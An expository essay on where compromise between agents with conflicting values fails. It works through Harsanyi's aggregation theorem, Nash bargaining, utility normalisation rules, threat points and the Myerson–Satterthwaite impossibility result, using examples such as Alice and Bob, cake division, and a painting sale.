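# Where compromise between agents with incompatible values breaks down

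## Joint utility maximisation and what it assumes

Joint utility maximisation is a form of cooperation between agents who want different things. Each agent has a utility function, a numerical scale of how much it wants each possible outcome. The agents add these functions together with agreed weights, and all of them act to maximise the weighted sum, called the compromise utility function, rather than their own functions. The idea belongs partly to welfare economics, the study of how a society should rank outcomes when its members disagree, and partly to bargaining theory, the study of which deal the parties should strike when many deals would benefit them all.

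Under good conditions, agents who maximise a joint utility function can all end up better off than if each had looked after itself, and they miss no opportunity for mutual gain. But the conditions are demanding. For instance, the parties have to know what everyone wants, and people in a negotiation often have good reasons to hide it. When a condition fails, the amount of benefit that remains and the chance of fixing the problem vary greatly from case to case.

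### Values that conflict and still leave room for a deal

Two agents have incompatible values when no single outcome is best for both, which is a much weaker condition than total opposition. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements competing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitat. The two sides are equally strong and the winner gets everything, so if each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each expects 50 from the contest. But the ecologists care more about species diversity and large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore settle for removing about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of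 every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this guaranteed outcome at about 60.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Both sides have diminishing returns to control: the first things they secure matter most to them, so each can give up what it values little in return for what it values a lot. If the two sets of values were exact opposites, no such exchange would exist. This kind of exchange also fails for agents with increasing returns. Tomasik's example is an agent who values a happy brain by the square of its size. A 50% chance of getting all the available matter $M$ is worth $M^2/2$ to this agent, and half the matter for certain is worth only $(M/2)^2 = M^2/4$, so it would rather fight at even odds than split the matter. Two such agents might still agree to toss a coin for all the matter and avoid the losses from fighting. Tomasik thinks such agents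 are rare.

### Utility scales and weights

The numbers on a utility scale come from choices under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the construction with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we assign the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability $p$ at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability $p$ and a coconut otherwise. If the person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory (consistency conditions, such as never ranking three options in a circle), the utility of any gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

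Bananas and coconuts were an arbitrary choice of endpoints. Other endpoints would stretch and shift the scale without changing a single preference, so a utility function has no natural zero and no natural unit. It follows that a utility of 10 for Alice and 3 for Bob does not make Alice better off than Bob. The weights $\lambda_i$ in a compromise utility function

$$u^* = \lambda_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 u_2 + \dots + \lambda_n u_n$$

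therefore do two jobs at once: they convert between the parties' units, and they settle how much each party counts.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no compromise, and a party's gains from trade are what the compromise gives it beyond that. Few agents would accept a compromise that left them worse off, so theorists usually impose a participation constraint, which requires that each party expect to do at least as well with the agreement as without it.

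### Alice and Bob

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend on Alice's values or on Bob's. Write $A$ for what Alice spends on her own values and $B$ for what Bob spends on hers. Alice's utility is linear in the total:

$$u_{Alice} = A + B$$

Bob's utility has diminishing returns, separately for what Alice spends on him and for what he spends on himself:

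$$u_{Bob} = \sqrt{2(10-A)} + \sqrt{2(5-B)}$$

With either budget, it takes half a unit of resource to give Bob one unit of utility, 2 units to give him two, and 4.5 to give him three.

If each party spends everything on its own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. This disagreement point is wasteful because the last units Bob spends on his own values add little to his utility, while the first units Alice could spend on them would add much more. Suppose Alice spends half a unit on Bob's values, which gives him one unit of utility, and Bob in return spends 2 of his 5 units on Alice's. Alice rises to 11.5 and Bob to 3.45. They can still do better, because Bob's utility now comes from 0.5 units of Alice's resource and 3 of his own, and with diminishing returns an even split of the same total produces more. If each spends 1.75 units on Bob's values, Alice stays at 11.5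 and Bob reaches 3.74.

| Arrangement | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on Bob | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| A first swap | 0.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 3.45 |
| Same total, split evenly | 1.75 | 1.75 | 11.5 | 3.74 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Every Pareto optimal deal that both would accept has this even split. If each spends $y$ on Bob's values, Alice gets $15 - 2y$ and Bob gets $2\sqrt{2y}$. Pareto optimality doesn't favour any of the acceptable deals over the others, and they range from (12.5, 3.16), where Alice takes the whole gain, to (10, 4.47), where Bob does.

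The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains from trade. Here that means maximising

$$(5 - s^2)(2s - \sqrt{10})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3s^2 - \sqrt{10}\,s - 5 = 0$, so $s \approx 1.92$. Alice keeps about 8.15 of her 10 units for her own values, and Bob gives her about 3.15 of his 5. Alice ends at 11.31, a gain of 1.31, and Bob ends at 3.84, a gain of 0.68.

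One reason to maximise a product is that the chosen deal does not depend on anybody's choice of units. Multiplying Alice's utility scale by a hundred makes every candidate product a hundred times larger, so the same deal still wins. According to Treutlein, maximising the product is the only rule that combines this property with Pareto optimality, equal treatment of the parties, and the condition that removing unchosen options does not change the choice. Models of haggling also support the rule. If two parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries some risk that talks collapse, their equilibrium deal approaches Nash's as that risk shrinks to zero.

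With Alice's weight set at 1, Alice and Bob reach the Nash outcome only if they both maximise $u_{Alice} + 1.92\,u_{Bob}$. But Bob's weight depends on the circumstances. If he started with 8 units instead of 5, it would be about 2.43.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Nothing so far shows that a compromise has to take the form of a weighted sum. The argument that it does goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about the welfare of a society, but the reasoning carries over to any group that wants a common ranking of outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

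- Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The common ranking obeys them too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the common ranking, and if in addition someone finds it strictly better, the common ranking puts it strictly higher.

Any common ranking that meets all three is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights. (Greaves writes it as a plain sum, which comes to the same thing, since anyone can absorb the weights into the choice of units.)

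Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use another fruit example to show why. Alice (Ann in their paper) and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. The compromise gives a score of 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. What score $x$ should it give when Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

Alice and Bob are offered two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them a coconut each. In the second, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Alice has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so a compromise that respects their unanimous indifference must rank the tosses equally. This breaks the joint outcome of an apple for Alice and a strawberry for Bob into two outcomes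 where only one person gets anything better than a coconut.

When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Alice has a stake, so the compromise must follow her preferences. If an apple is worth a chance $a$ of a banana to her, then an apple for Alice scores $a \times w$, where $w$ is the score of a banana for Alice and a coconut for Bob. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob scores $s \times v$, where $s$ is Bob's utility for a strawberry and $v$ is the score of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Alice. The first toss is worth $x/2$ and the second $(aw + sv)/2$. They are equal, so $x = aw + sv$, which is the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities weighted by $w$ and $v$.

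Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but the theorem is correct. Fishburn published a correct proof in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984), and others followed, including one in Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) that uses no outside mathematical results. The conclusion is also fairly robust. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a common ranking that violates the unanimity condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

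Some philosophers find the result too good to be true. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* traces the result to one step in the argument. Suppose a common ranking gave less credit for each further increase in Alice's utility. It would then rank a certain 0.5 for Alice above an even chance of 0 or 1. Alice is indifferent between these and Bob is unaffected, so the ranking would violate the unanimity condition. The post argues that each of Harsanyi's assumptions looks harmless alone, but that together they rule out many reasonable views about how overall goodness depends on the good of individuals, such as the view that the worse off have priority.

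This complaint has some weight in ethics. It has less against a compromise that each agent must agree to, because the summed utilities already include each agent's own attitude to risk. An agent can hardly object that the compromise treats two gambles as equal when the agent does too.

Maximising a weighted sum may still seem unfair. Suppose Alice and Bob equally want a prize that cannot be divided. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether Alice gets the prize, Bob gets it, or they toss a coin, but many people would say that the coin toss is better. Greaves records objections of this kind from critics who doubt that a ranking meant to be impartial should obey the expected utility axioms at all. The Nash product favours the coin toss, because giving the prize outright to one party leaves the other with no gain and makes the product zero. No ranking that obeys the expected utility axioms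 can place a coin toss above both of its possible results, which fits Peitler and Schlag's observation that the Nash solution does not come from maximising any such ranking. In a given problem, the Nash outcome maximises some weighted sum, but the parties have to find the outcome before they can work out the weights.

Harsanyi's conditions do not fix the weights. Oesterheld notes that the version of the theorem he uses allows weights of zero, so even a sum that puts all the weight on one's own utility is consistent with it.

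### Why everyone needs the same weights

Oesterheld argued that parties miss possible gains if each takes some account of the others but still slightly favours itself. His argument considers two agents in symmetrical positions, each of whom will sometimes face a choice between $x$ for itself and slightly more than $x$ for the other. Both do better over time if both always choose the larger amount, and any bias towards themselves makes them pass up the exchanges in which the two amounts are closest. He was "moderately confident" that this holds for every biased compromise, but had no formal proof.

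Treutlein later supplied one for a large class of cases. It requires additive separability, meaning that each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each party's actions, so that what Alice does for Bob is worth the same to him whatever Bob does. In symbols, $u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_j u_{i,j}(a_j)$. The utilities in the Alice and Bob example have this form. The utility of a party who cares about average happiness does not, since the effect of adding one happy person depends on how happy everybody else is. Separability also fails in Oesterheld's example of an agent who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist and has no use for a second. When separability holds, the compromise utility function splits up in the same way, and each party can maximise its own part of the sum without knowing what the others are doing.

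Treutlein proves that if all parties maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with every weight positive, the result is Pareto optimal. If two parties use weights that differ by more than a constant factor, and the boundary of what each party can bring about is smooth, the result is not Pareto optimal.

Someone who maximises a weighted sum of utilities keeps shifting resources until the rate at which they can turn one party's utility into another's matches the ratio of the weights. If Alice and Bob use different ratios, they stop at different rates. Both can then gain if each shifts some resources towards the utility they can produce with less loss of the other.

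In the example, suppose Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of $\alpha$ and Bob gives it $\beta$, while both give Alice's utility a weight of 1. As long as neither budget runs out, Alice ends with $15 - (\alpha^2 + \beta^2)/2$ and Bob with $\alpha + \beta$. If Alice uses 1 and Bob uses 3, so that each favours their own utility, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If both use 2, Alice gets 11 and Bob still gets 4. The bias therefore removes Alice's entire gain without benefiting Bob. The extreme case is no compromise at all, where Alice gives Bob's utility no weight and Bob gives it so much that he spends his whole budget on it.

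Smoothness matters because, at a kink in the boundary, a range of weights selects the same action, so small disagreements about weights may do no harm.

### What the ideal takes for granted

Maximising utility with shared weights produces a Pareto optimal outcome, but not necessarily one that both parties would accept. If Alice and Bob both give Bob's utility a weight of 1, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2, which is less than Bob would get alone. Only weights between about 1.58 and 2.24 satisfy both participation constraints, and within that range Alice prefers the lowest weight and Bob the highest. Joint utility maximisation therefore assumes that acceptable weights exist and that the parties can agree on them. This assumption can be tested while the others still hold by dividing resources between parties who know each other's values but have not agreed on weights.

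The example also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's preferences. The weight of 1.92 was calculated from Bob's square-root utility function, and if only Bob knows how quickly his returns diminish, he can misreport them to get better terms. The smallest case of this problem is a sale in which the buyer and seller each hide what the good is worth to them. The problem gets worse when a large group must pay for a shared project, because each member can claim not to care about it and let the others pay.

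Harsanyi's argument also assumes, less obviously, that the parties agree on the probabilities in every gamble. When their probabilities differ, Peitler and Schlag report, a common ranking cannot in general both respect unanimous preferences and satisfy the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Joint plans between agents with different beliefs face this problem directly. It takes another form when one party learns something new while an agreement is in force, because a deal that everyone welcomed beforehand may then look bad to that party.

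A weighted sum also requires a list of whose utilities to include, which assumes that the parties can be identified. This assumption may not hold in exchanges among strangers who can change their names. Someone who joins under two names would be counted twice, and someone who cheats can escape the consequences by returning under a new name.

Treutlein's bargaining model also assumes a binding agreement, which it needs because each side in the example can gain by breaking the deal. If Alice keeps her side of the Nash deal while Bob spends all 5 of his units on himself, Bob gets 5.08 instead of 3.84, and Alice drops to 8.15, well below the 10 she could have had alone. If Alice instead keeps all her resources while Bob honours the deal, she gets 13.15 and he gets 1.92. The assumption is harder to meet in cancelled donations and vote swaps between people with opposed aims. In a vote swap, the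 secret ballot hides whether the other side did what it promised.

Cooperation with agents whom nobody can contact makes nearly all of these assumptions harder to satisfy, because the parties cannot ask what the others want or check what they do. Even parties who meet every condition must still work out which actions maximise the sum. Alice and Bob could do this by solving one quadratic equation. In larger problems the calculation may be too hard for anyone, and the parties then have to act without knowing exactly what the compromise requires.

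## Dividing resources when the values are known but the weights are not

A compromise can fail even when all the parties know what the others want, own and can do, because they still have to agree on how much each party's utility counts. Oesterheld shows how hard this is with an example involving three people and six cakes.

Player 1 likes vanilla cake twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Each player's utility grows in proportion to the cake they eat, so with $s$ for strawberry cakes and $v$ for vanilla cakes we can write

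$$u_1 = s + 2v, \qquad u_2 = 4s + v, \qquad u_3 = s + v$$

Player 1 owns one cake of each flavour, player 2 owns three vanilla cakes, and player 3 owns one strawberry cake. If they all eat their own cake, their utilities are 3, 3 and 1. Oesterheld points out that they could get 5, 4 and 2 if player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had the other strawberry cake, and player 3 had two vanilla cakes. They could still improve on this by swapping player 1's strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, which would raise player 1's utility to 6 and leave player 3's unchanged.

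### Why the scales cannot simply be added

If we choose among these deals by maximising the sum of the three formulas, the result depends on how we scale each formula. With the formulas as written, a strawberry cake adds most to the total if player 2 eats it, and a vanilla cake adds most if player 1 does. The utilities are then 8, 8 and 0, and player 3 loses even the cake she brought. But $10s + 10v$ describes player 3's preferences exactly as well as $s + v$ does, and with that formula she gets all six cakes.

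We can't determine which formula is right from how the players choose between cakes. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum of utilities but doesn't specify the weights. He proposed giving everyone equal weight, but he assumed that the utilities were already in equal units, so his proposal only turns the problem of choosing weights into a problem of choosing units.

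In the cake case, careful weighting doesn't help much either. For almost any set of weights, maximising the weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to a single player and all the vanilla to a single player, so at least one of the three gets nothing. The exception is when the weights produce a tie. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, a strawberry cake adds 4 to the sum whether player 2 or player 3 eats it, and a vanilla cake adds 4 whether player 1 or player 3 eats it. The deal that gives 6, 4 and 2 then maximises the sum, but so does giving player 3 everything, or giving player 1 all the vanilla and player 3 all the strawberry, which leaves player 2 with nothing in return for three cakes.

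The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, is about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9 here, and it corresponds to exactly these weights. Players who know only the weights could still miss it. Alice and Bob avoided this trouble because Bob's diminishing returns meant that each set of weights selected a single outcome. With proportional returns, the players have to agree on who gets which cake. (Oesterheld makes this point about players who already know what each of them owns. Weights that they fix before they find out could still benefit everyone on average.)

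### Equal ranges

Range normalisation, a popular way to put utilities on a common scale, sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, then adds the results with equal weights. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and making their utilities for all the options sum to 1 (reported in MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, 2020). These rules favour different people, and symmetry alone is not a reason to pick one over another.

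Oesterheld's more damaging objection is that range normalisation can leave a party worse off than no compromise at all. His example is a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. To put numbers on it, suppose the millionaire has 100 units of a resource and the beggar has 1, and each party gets utility from each budget equal to the square root of the amount spent on that party's goals. Without a compromise, the millionaire gets 10 and the beggar gets 1. Either would get 11 with both budgets and 0 with neither, so their ranges are already equal and the rule gives them equal weights. The sum of their utilities is then highest when both budgets are split in half, which gives each party about 7.8, less than the 10 the millionaire would get alone.

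The millionaire will refuse to give up 2.2 units of utility for nothing, but she should accept a deal in which both parties spend a tenth of their budgets on the beggar's wishes. She would then get 10.4 and the beggar would get 3.5. Maximising a weighted sum leads to this deal only if the beggar's utility counts for a third as much as hers. That weight depends on who owns what, so it cannot be worked out from the ranges.

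The rule can fail even when agents are equally wealthy. Oesterheld imagines two equally powerful agents, one of whom has a single wish that is very rarely attainable and cares little about anything else. The other divides all states of the world into good and bad, and most decisions affect her chances of a good one. An ordinary decision might change her utility by 0.2 and his by 0.001, so an equal-range compromise would nearly always serve her. The two have similar influence only on the rare occasions when his wish is within reach, so he may well decide that the compromise isn't worth joining. As a rule of thumb, Oesterheld suggests that people should perhaps give such rare opportunities disproportionate attention, since agents like him would otherwise have little incentive to take part.

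### Equal variances

Variance normalisation takes every option into account, not just the best and worst as range normalisation does. It rescales utilities so that all parties have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean utility). This partly helps the agent with the rare wish. Suppose one option in a hundred grants his wish, while half of all options are good for the other agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, his utility has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and hers 0.5, so the rule gives his utility about five times the weight of hers.

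The main argument for the rule is that it gives everyone an equal say. In Treutlein's set-up, the parties submit utility functions like votes, and a social utility function combines them. If we assume near-total ignorance about which options will come up and what people will want, equalising variances makes all parties equally likely to change which option ranks first. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two proofs in support of variance, each using a different definition of "equal say". Under either definition, other assumptions they consider reasonable lead to other rules, such as range normalisation, but only variance does well under both. Their conclusion is tentative, and the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked with them on the question, goes further and concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

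Treutlein rejects variance normalisation for compromises because a party can expect to lose from it. In his example, player 1 chooses between $a_1$ and $b_1$ and player 2 chooses between $a_2$ and $b_2$.

| Actions | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1, b_2$ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| $b_1, a_2$ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| $b_1, b_2$ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without a compromise, the players choose $a_1$ and $a_2$, because each player does better with that action whatever the other does. If the four outcomes are treated as equally likely, Player 1's utilities have a mean of −2 and differ from it by 2, 1, 1 and 2. Player 2's have a mean of 1 and differ from it by 1, 2, 2 and 1. The variances are equal, so the rule gives both players the same weight, and the sum of their utilities is highest at $b_1, a_2$. Player 1 gets −1 there, compared with 0 without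 a compromise.

No mutually beneficial deal was possible in this example, because $b_2$ hurts both players and player 2 therefore has nothing to offer. But variance normalisation also fails the millionaire, who does have a good deal available. If all ways of spending the two budgets are equally likely, her utility has the same variance as the beggar's, and under the rule they again split everything in half.

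The result also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose player 2 could also injure itself, which would lower its utility from 3 to −20 when player 1 plays $b_1$ and leave player 1 as well off as $a_2$ would. With six equally likely outcomes, player 2's standard deviation rises to about 10.7, while player 1's is 1.5. Player 2's gain of 3 now counts for less than player 1's loss of 1, so the rule switches to $a_1, a_2$, which spares player 1 that loss.

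Rescaling utilities separately for each decision can also leave both parties worse off. Suppose a choice on Monday gives either 10 to Alice or 1 to Bob, and a choice on Tuesday gives either 1 to Alice or 10 to Bob. If utilities are rescaled each day, Alice and Bob appear to have equal stakes on both days, so favouring Bob on Monday and Alice on Tuesday looks as good as the reverse, even though it gives them 1 each instead of 10 each. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to rescale once, across all the decisions that might arise, and they show that rescaling case by case can also recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every moral theory under consideration.

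Equal say seems a reasonable aim for voters, who have to live with the result, or for one person torn between moral theories. A party to a compromise, however, can keep its resources and leave. It is less likely to leave if it knows nothing about its prospects, because it then has no particular reason to expect a loss. But as Treutlein replies, even poorly informed parties have some beliefs about whether they will gain, and a rational party that expects to lose won't join.

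Oesterheld proposes choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. This still requires comparing gains between people, but a mistake does less harm here because a bad choice of units changes how the parties divide the gains without turning anyone's gain into a loss. Another option is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which sets the disagreement point at 0 and each party's best possible outcome at 1, then gives everyone an equal fraction of that distance. For Alice and Bob, this yields 10.96 and 4.02, compared with 11.31 and 3.84 under the Nash solution. Both solutions leave Alice and Bob better off than they would be alone, because both start from the disagreement point.

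### What happens if there is no deal

The disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get without a deal, can matter more than the choice of bargaining rule. Tomasik shows this with his deep ecologists and animal welfarists, who can either compromise or fight for total control. He supposes that if the welfarists get utility $W$, the ecologists can get at most $100 - W^2/100$. When each side has a 50% chance of winning the fight, the disagreement point is (50, 50), and the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists instead have an 80% chance of winning, the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89, even though both sides' values and the set of possible deals are the same.

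In that example, everybody knows what happens when talks fail. Often, though, the parties have to decide what they would do without a deal, and they may choose it to influence the negotiation. The simplest assumption is that each would pursue its own interests without coordinating. This produces a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no party can gain by changing its own action alone. In 1953, Nash proposed a different disagreement point, which Treutlein calls the threat point. The parties first choose what they will do if there is no deal, knowing that the bargaining solution will take those actions as its starting point, so they choose whatever improves their final share, even if carrying it out would hurt them.

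Treutlein gives an example in which two players each get 3 if they don't coordinate. By cooperating, they could reach (4, 4), (2, 5), or a lottery between the two. Starting from (3, 3), the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4). But player 2 also has an action that would lower player 1's payoff from 3 to −3 and its own from 3 to 2. If player 2 can commit to this threat, the starting point becomes (−3, 2) and the solution moves to (2.5, 4.75), which leaves player 1 worse off than if the two had never negotiated.

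Nash defended the threat point with axioms, one of which is that taking options away from a player can never help that player. Treutlein objects that people often cannot credibly commit to an action that hurts them, and that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. I find the second objection appealing but incomplete.

Telling a threat from a hard bargain requires a default outcome for comparison, as Treutlein notes, but the parties are arguing about that default.

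Uncoordinated behaviour also has a weakness as a starting point when there are more than two parties. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who act separately get 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other, they get 8 each, and player 3 drops to 5 because it no longer benefits from their separate projects. Player 3 might insist on at least the 15 it gets when nobody cooperates. But no deal can give player 3 that much and also give players 1 and 2 the 8 each that they can secure by themselves, so players 1 and 2 will reject its demand. Treutlein suggests a starting point that allows for such side deals but excludes outright threats. In this example, it lowers player 3's claim from 15 to 5.

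### Power and fairness

Tomasik concludes from the role of the disagreement point that the terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. A faction with a 20% chance of winning everything can expect 20 from fighting, so it will reject any offer below 20, and a faction with an 80% chance will reject anything below 80. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated split, roughly in line with their chances of winning, to a war. Future power matters too. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals could grow a lot, so he would not settle early for small concessions, much as the founders of a growing company might refuse to sell, though he adds that founders who hold out sometimes end up with less.

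Giving people more say because they are stronger in a fight seems unfair, since most people think everyone deserves an equal say. Tomasik concedes that his view amounts to "might makes right" and offends these intuitions, but he sees no alternative. People can still care about everyone equally in their own utility functions, but they can't make a stronger party accept a deal that is worse for it than fighting.

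This argument supports a minimum for each party but doesn't settle how to divide the rest. In the 80–20 case, the welfarists could get anything from 20 to about 44.7 without making the ecologists worse off than a fight would. Fairness could decide where in that range they end up, but bargaining leverage also matters. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser, which suggests that two thirds of the resources should go to paperclips. But if the staple maximiser knows how to fit paperclips inside its staples, it can offer to do so in exchange for more than a third. Power-based compromise also gives each side a reason to spend resources on becoming better at fighting, even if both expect to settle.

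### Values that leave little to trade

Two parties have no joint gains to divide if one's utility is exactly the negative of the other's. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Even avoiding a fight cannot benefit both, because whatever one side loses in the fight, the other gains.

Compromise can also fail to benefit parties who aren't hostile. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Each ton the queen turns into staples is a ton of paperclips lost, and the reverse is true for the king, so neither gains from helping the other. If each gets more efficient with practice, splitting their efforts would reduce the total output of both goods.

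The usual reply is that real disagreements are rarely this complete. Two groups may be opposed on one issue and agree on another, and if one of them cares more about the shared issue, it can concede something on the disputed one in return for help with the shared one. Tomasik also considers competitors who need different resources. Paperclip maximisers want planets with iron and carbon, while agents who want to simulate happy lives need stars for energy, so the two can trade planets for stars even though neither values what the other makes.

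Lexical priorities pose a different difficulty. An agent has them if no amount of one good could compensate it for any loss of another. Someone might, for example, put the survival of a species above any amount of money. Such preferences violate continuity, one of the expected utility axioms, so no ordinary utility function can represent them. Oesterheld notes that a list of numbers can, with the later numbers used only to break ties. Ties are rare under uncertainty, because nearly every choice slightly affects the chances of achieving the top priority. He therefore suggests treating the agent as if it maximised only the top priority.

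This leaves room to trade over probabilities. No sum of money would persuade the species' defender to accept a 1% higher risk of extinction, but a 2% reduction in extinction risk from another source would. The defender would also pay a great deal of money for even a small reduction, so such an agent could be a very generous trading partner for anyone who can affect what it cares about most.

Unbounded utilities cause problems for the weighted sum itself. An agent whose utility has no upper limit has no best outcome to set at 1, so range normalisation is impossible. Any fixed positive weight can also let that agent dominate. With a weight of one thousandth, a one-in-a-million chance of $10^{12}$ units of utility still adds 1,000 to the sum, which far outweighs anything a party whose utility runs from 0 to 1 can contribute. The participation constraint protects the bounded party, and the two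 can again trade over probabilities. Conceding a one-in-a-million chance lowers the bounded party's expected utility by at most a millionth of its range, so it can accept little in return for long shots that the other agent values enormously.

People with sacred values may refuse to trade at all. According to Tomasik, who cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, offering people money to give up something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise. The effect appears in disputes over holy lands and in newer ones, such as the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme. This differs from a lexical priority because the offer itself makes the deal worse to the person who receives it. A model based only on who ends up with what would leave out this effect and predict that a larger payment helps. People seem more willing to concede something sacred when the other side does too, so a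 deal may still be possible if neither side offers money for the concession.

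## A sale in which buyer and seller hide what the good is worth to them

The cake owners, the millionaire and the beggar all knew what the others wanted. Without that knowledge, even a simple sale can fail. Suppose a seller owns a painting and a buyer might want it. Each knows what it is worth to them, but neither knows what it is worth to the other. If a dollar matters equally to both, we can add up their gains in dollars, which removes the problem of weights. Joint utility maximisation then means the painting should change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

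Say it is worth \$40 to the seller and \$60 to the buyer. If both tell the truth and split the difference, the price is \$50. If the seller claims that she values it at \$56, the price rises to \$58, and the buyer can't check. But if the buyer had valued it at \$50, the same lie would have prevented a sale that gained them \$10 between them. The seller doesn't know which buyer she is facing, so exaggerating gets her a better price at the risk of losing the sale. The buyer has the same incentive to understate. (The painting itself holds no surprises. A hidden flaw would be private information about the world, which causes different problems.)

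### Why it is enough to study honest reports

The buyer and seller could try sealed offers, several rounds of haggling, a mediator, or a procedure nobody has thought of yet. We can't test every procedure, but the revelation principle means we don't have to. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains the principle as follows.

In any equilibrium of a bargaining game, neither trader can gain by changing strategy. A broker could replace the game by asking both traders privately for their values, working out what each would have done in the game with that value, and carrying out the result. Lying to the broker would have the same effect as playing the original game as if one had a different value. Since neither trader could gain by doing that in the game, neither has a reason to lie to the broker, and the outcome is the same as before.

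A rule is incentive compatible if honesty is each trader's best policy when the other is honest too. The broker's rule meets this condition because the broker already exaggerates on the traders' behalf. So whatever a bargaining game can achieve in equilibrium, some incentive compatible rule can achieve as well. If no such rule can arrange every worthwhile sale, then no bargaining game can do so in equilibrium.

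### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Each trader knows their own value and regards the other's as a random draw, independent of their own.
- Each value can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both traders are risk neutral, and the painting's worth to them does not depend on how much money they have.
- Each trader can refuse to take part after learning their own value, so the participation constraint must hold for every possible value.
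- Nobody else puts money in.

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, under these conditions, no incentive compatible rule transfers the painting exactly when the buyer values it more.

To see why, suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a broker tries to arrange every worthwhile sale. A seller who values the painting at 0.5 can pretend to value it at 0.6. She would then gain what a 0.6 seller gains, plus 0.1 whenever the painting sells, because it is worth 0.1 less to her. To remove her reason to lie, the broker must leave her better off than the 0.6 seller by at least 0.1 times the 0.6 seller's chance of a sale. The same argument applies between 0.6 and 0.7, and so on up to a seller with a value of 1, who will stay away if she expects a loss.

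Adding up these steps in ever smaller sizes gives the least profit that keeps a seller honest. If every worthwhile sale happens, a seller with value $v$ sells with probability $1-v$, so she must expect at least

$$\int_v^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-v)^2}{2}$$

This equals the entire gain that a seller with her value can expect to create by trading. By the same reasoning, a buyer with value $v$ must expect at least $v^2/2$, which is again the entire gain. Each of these amounts averages 1/6 over all possible values. The broker therefore has to pay out the gains from trade twice, for a total of 1/3, but the sales produce only 1/6, so somebody else has to supply the rest.

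For other distributions, the shortfall is

$$\int_{a_B}^{b_S} F_S(t)\,\bigl(1-F_B(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $F_S(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ are the probabilities that the seller's and buyer's values lie below $t$, $a_B$ is the lowest value the buyer could have, and $b_S$ is the highest the seller could have. It is positive whenever the ranges overlap. If they don't overlap because every possible buyer values the painting more than every possible seller, a fixed price between the two ranges works perfectly.

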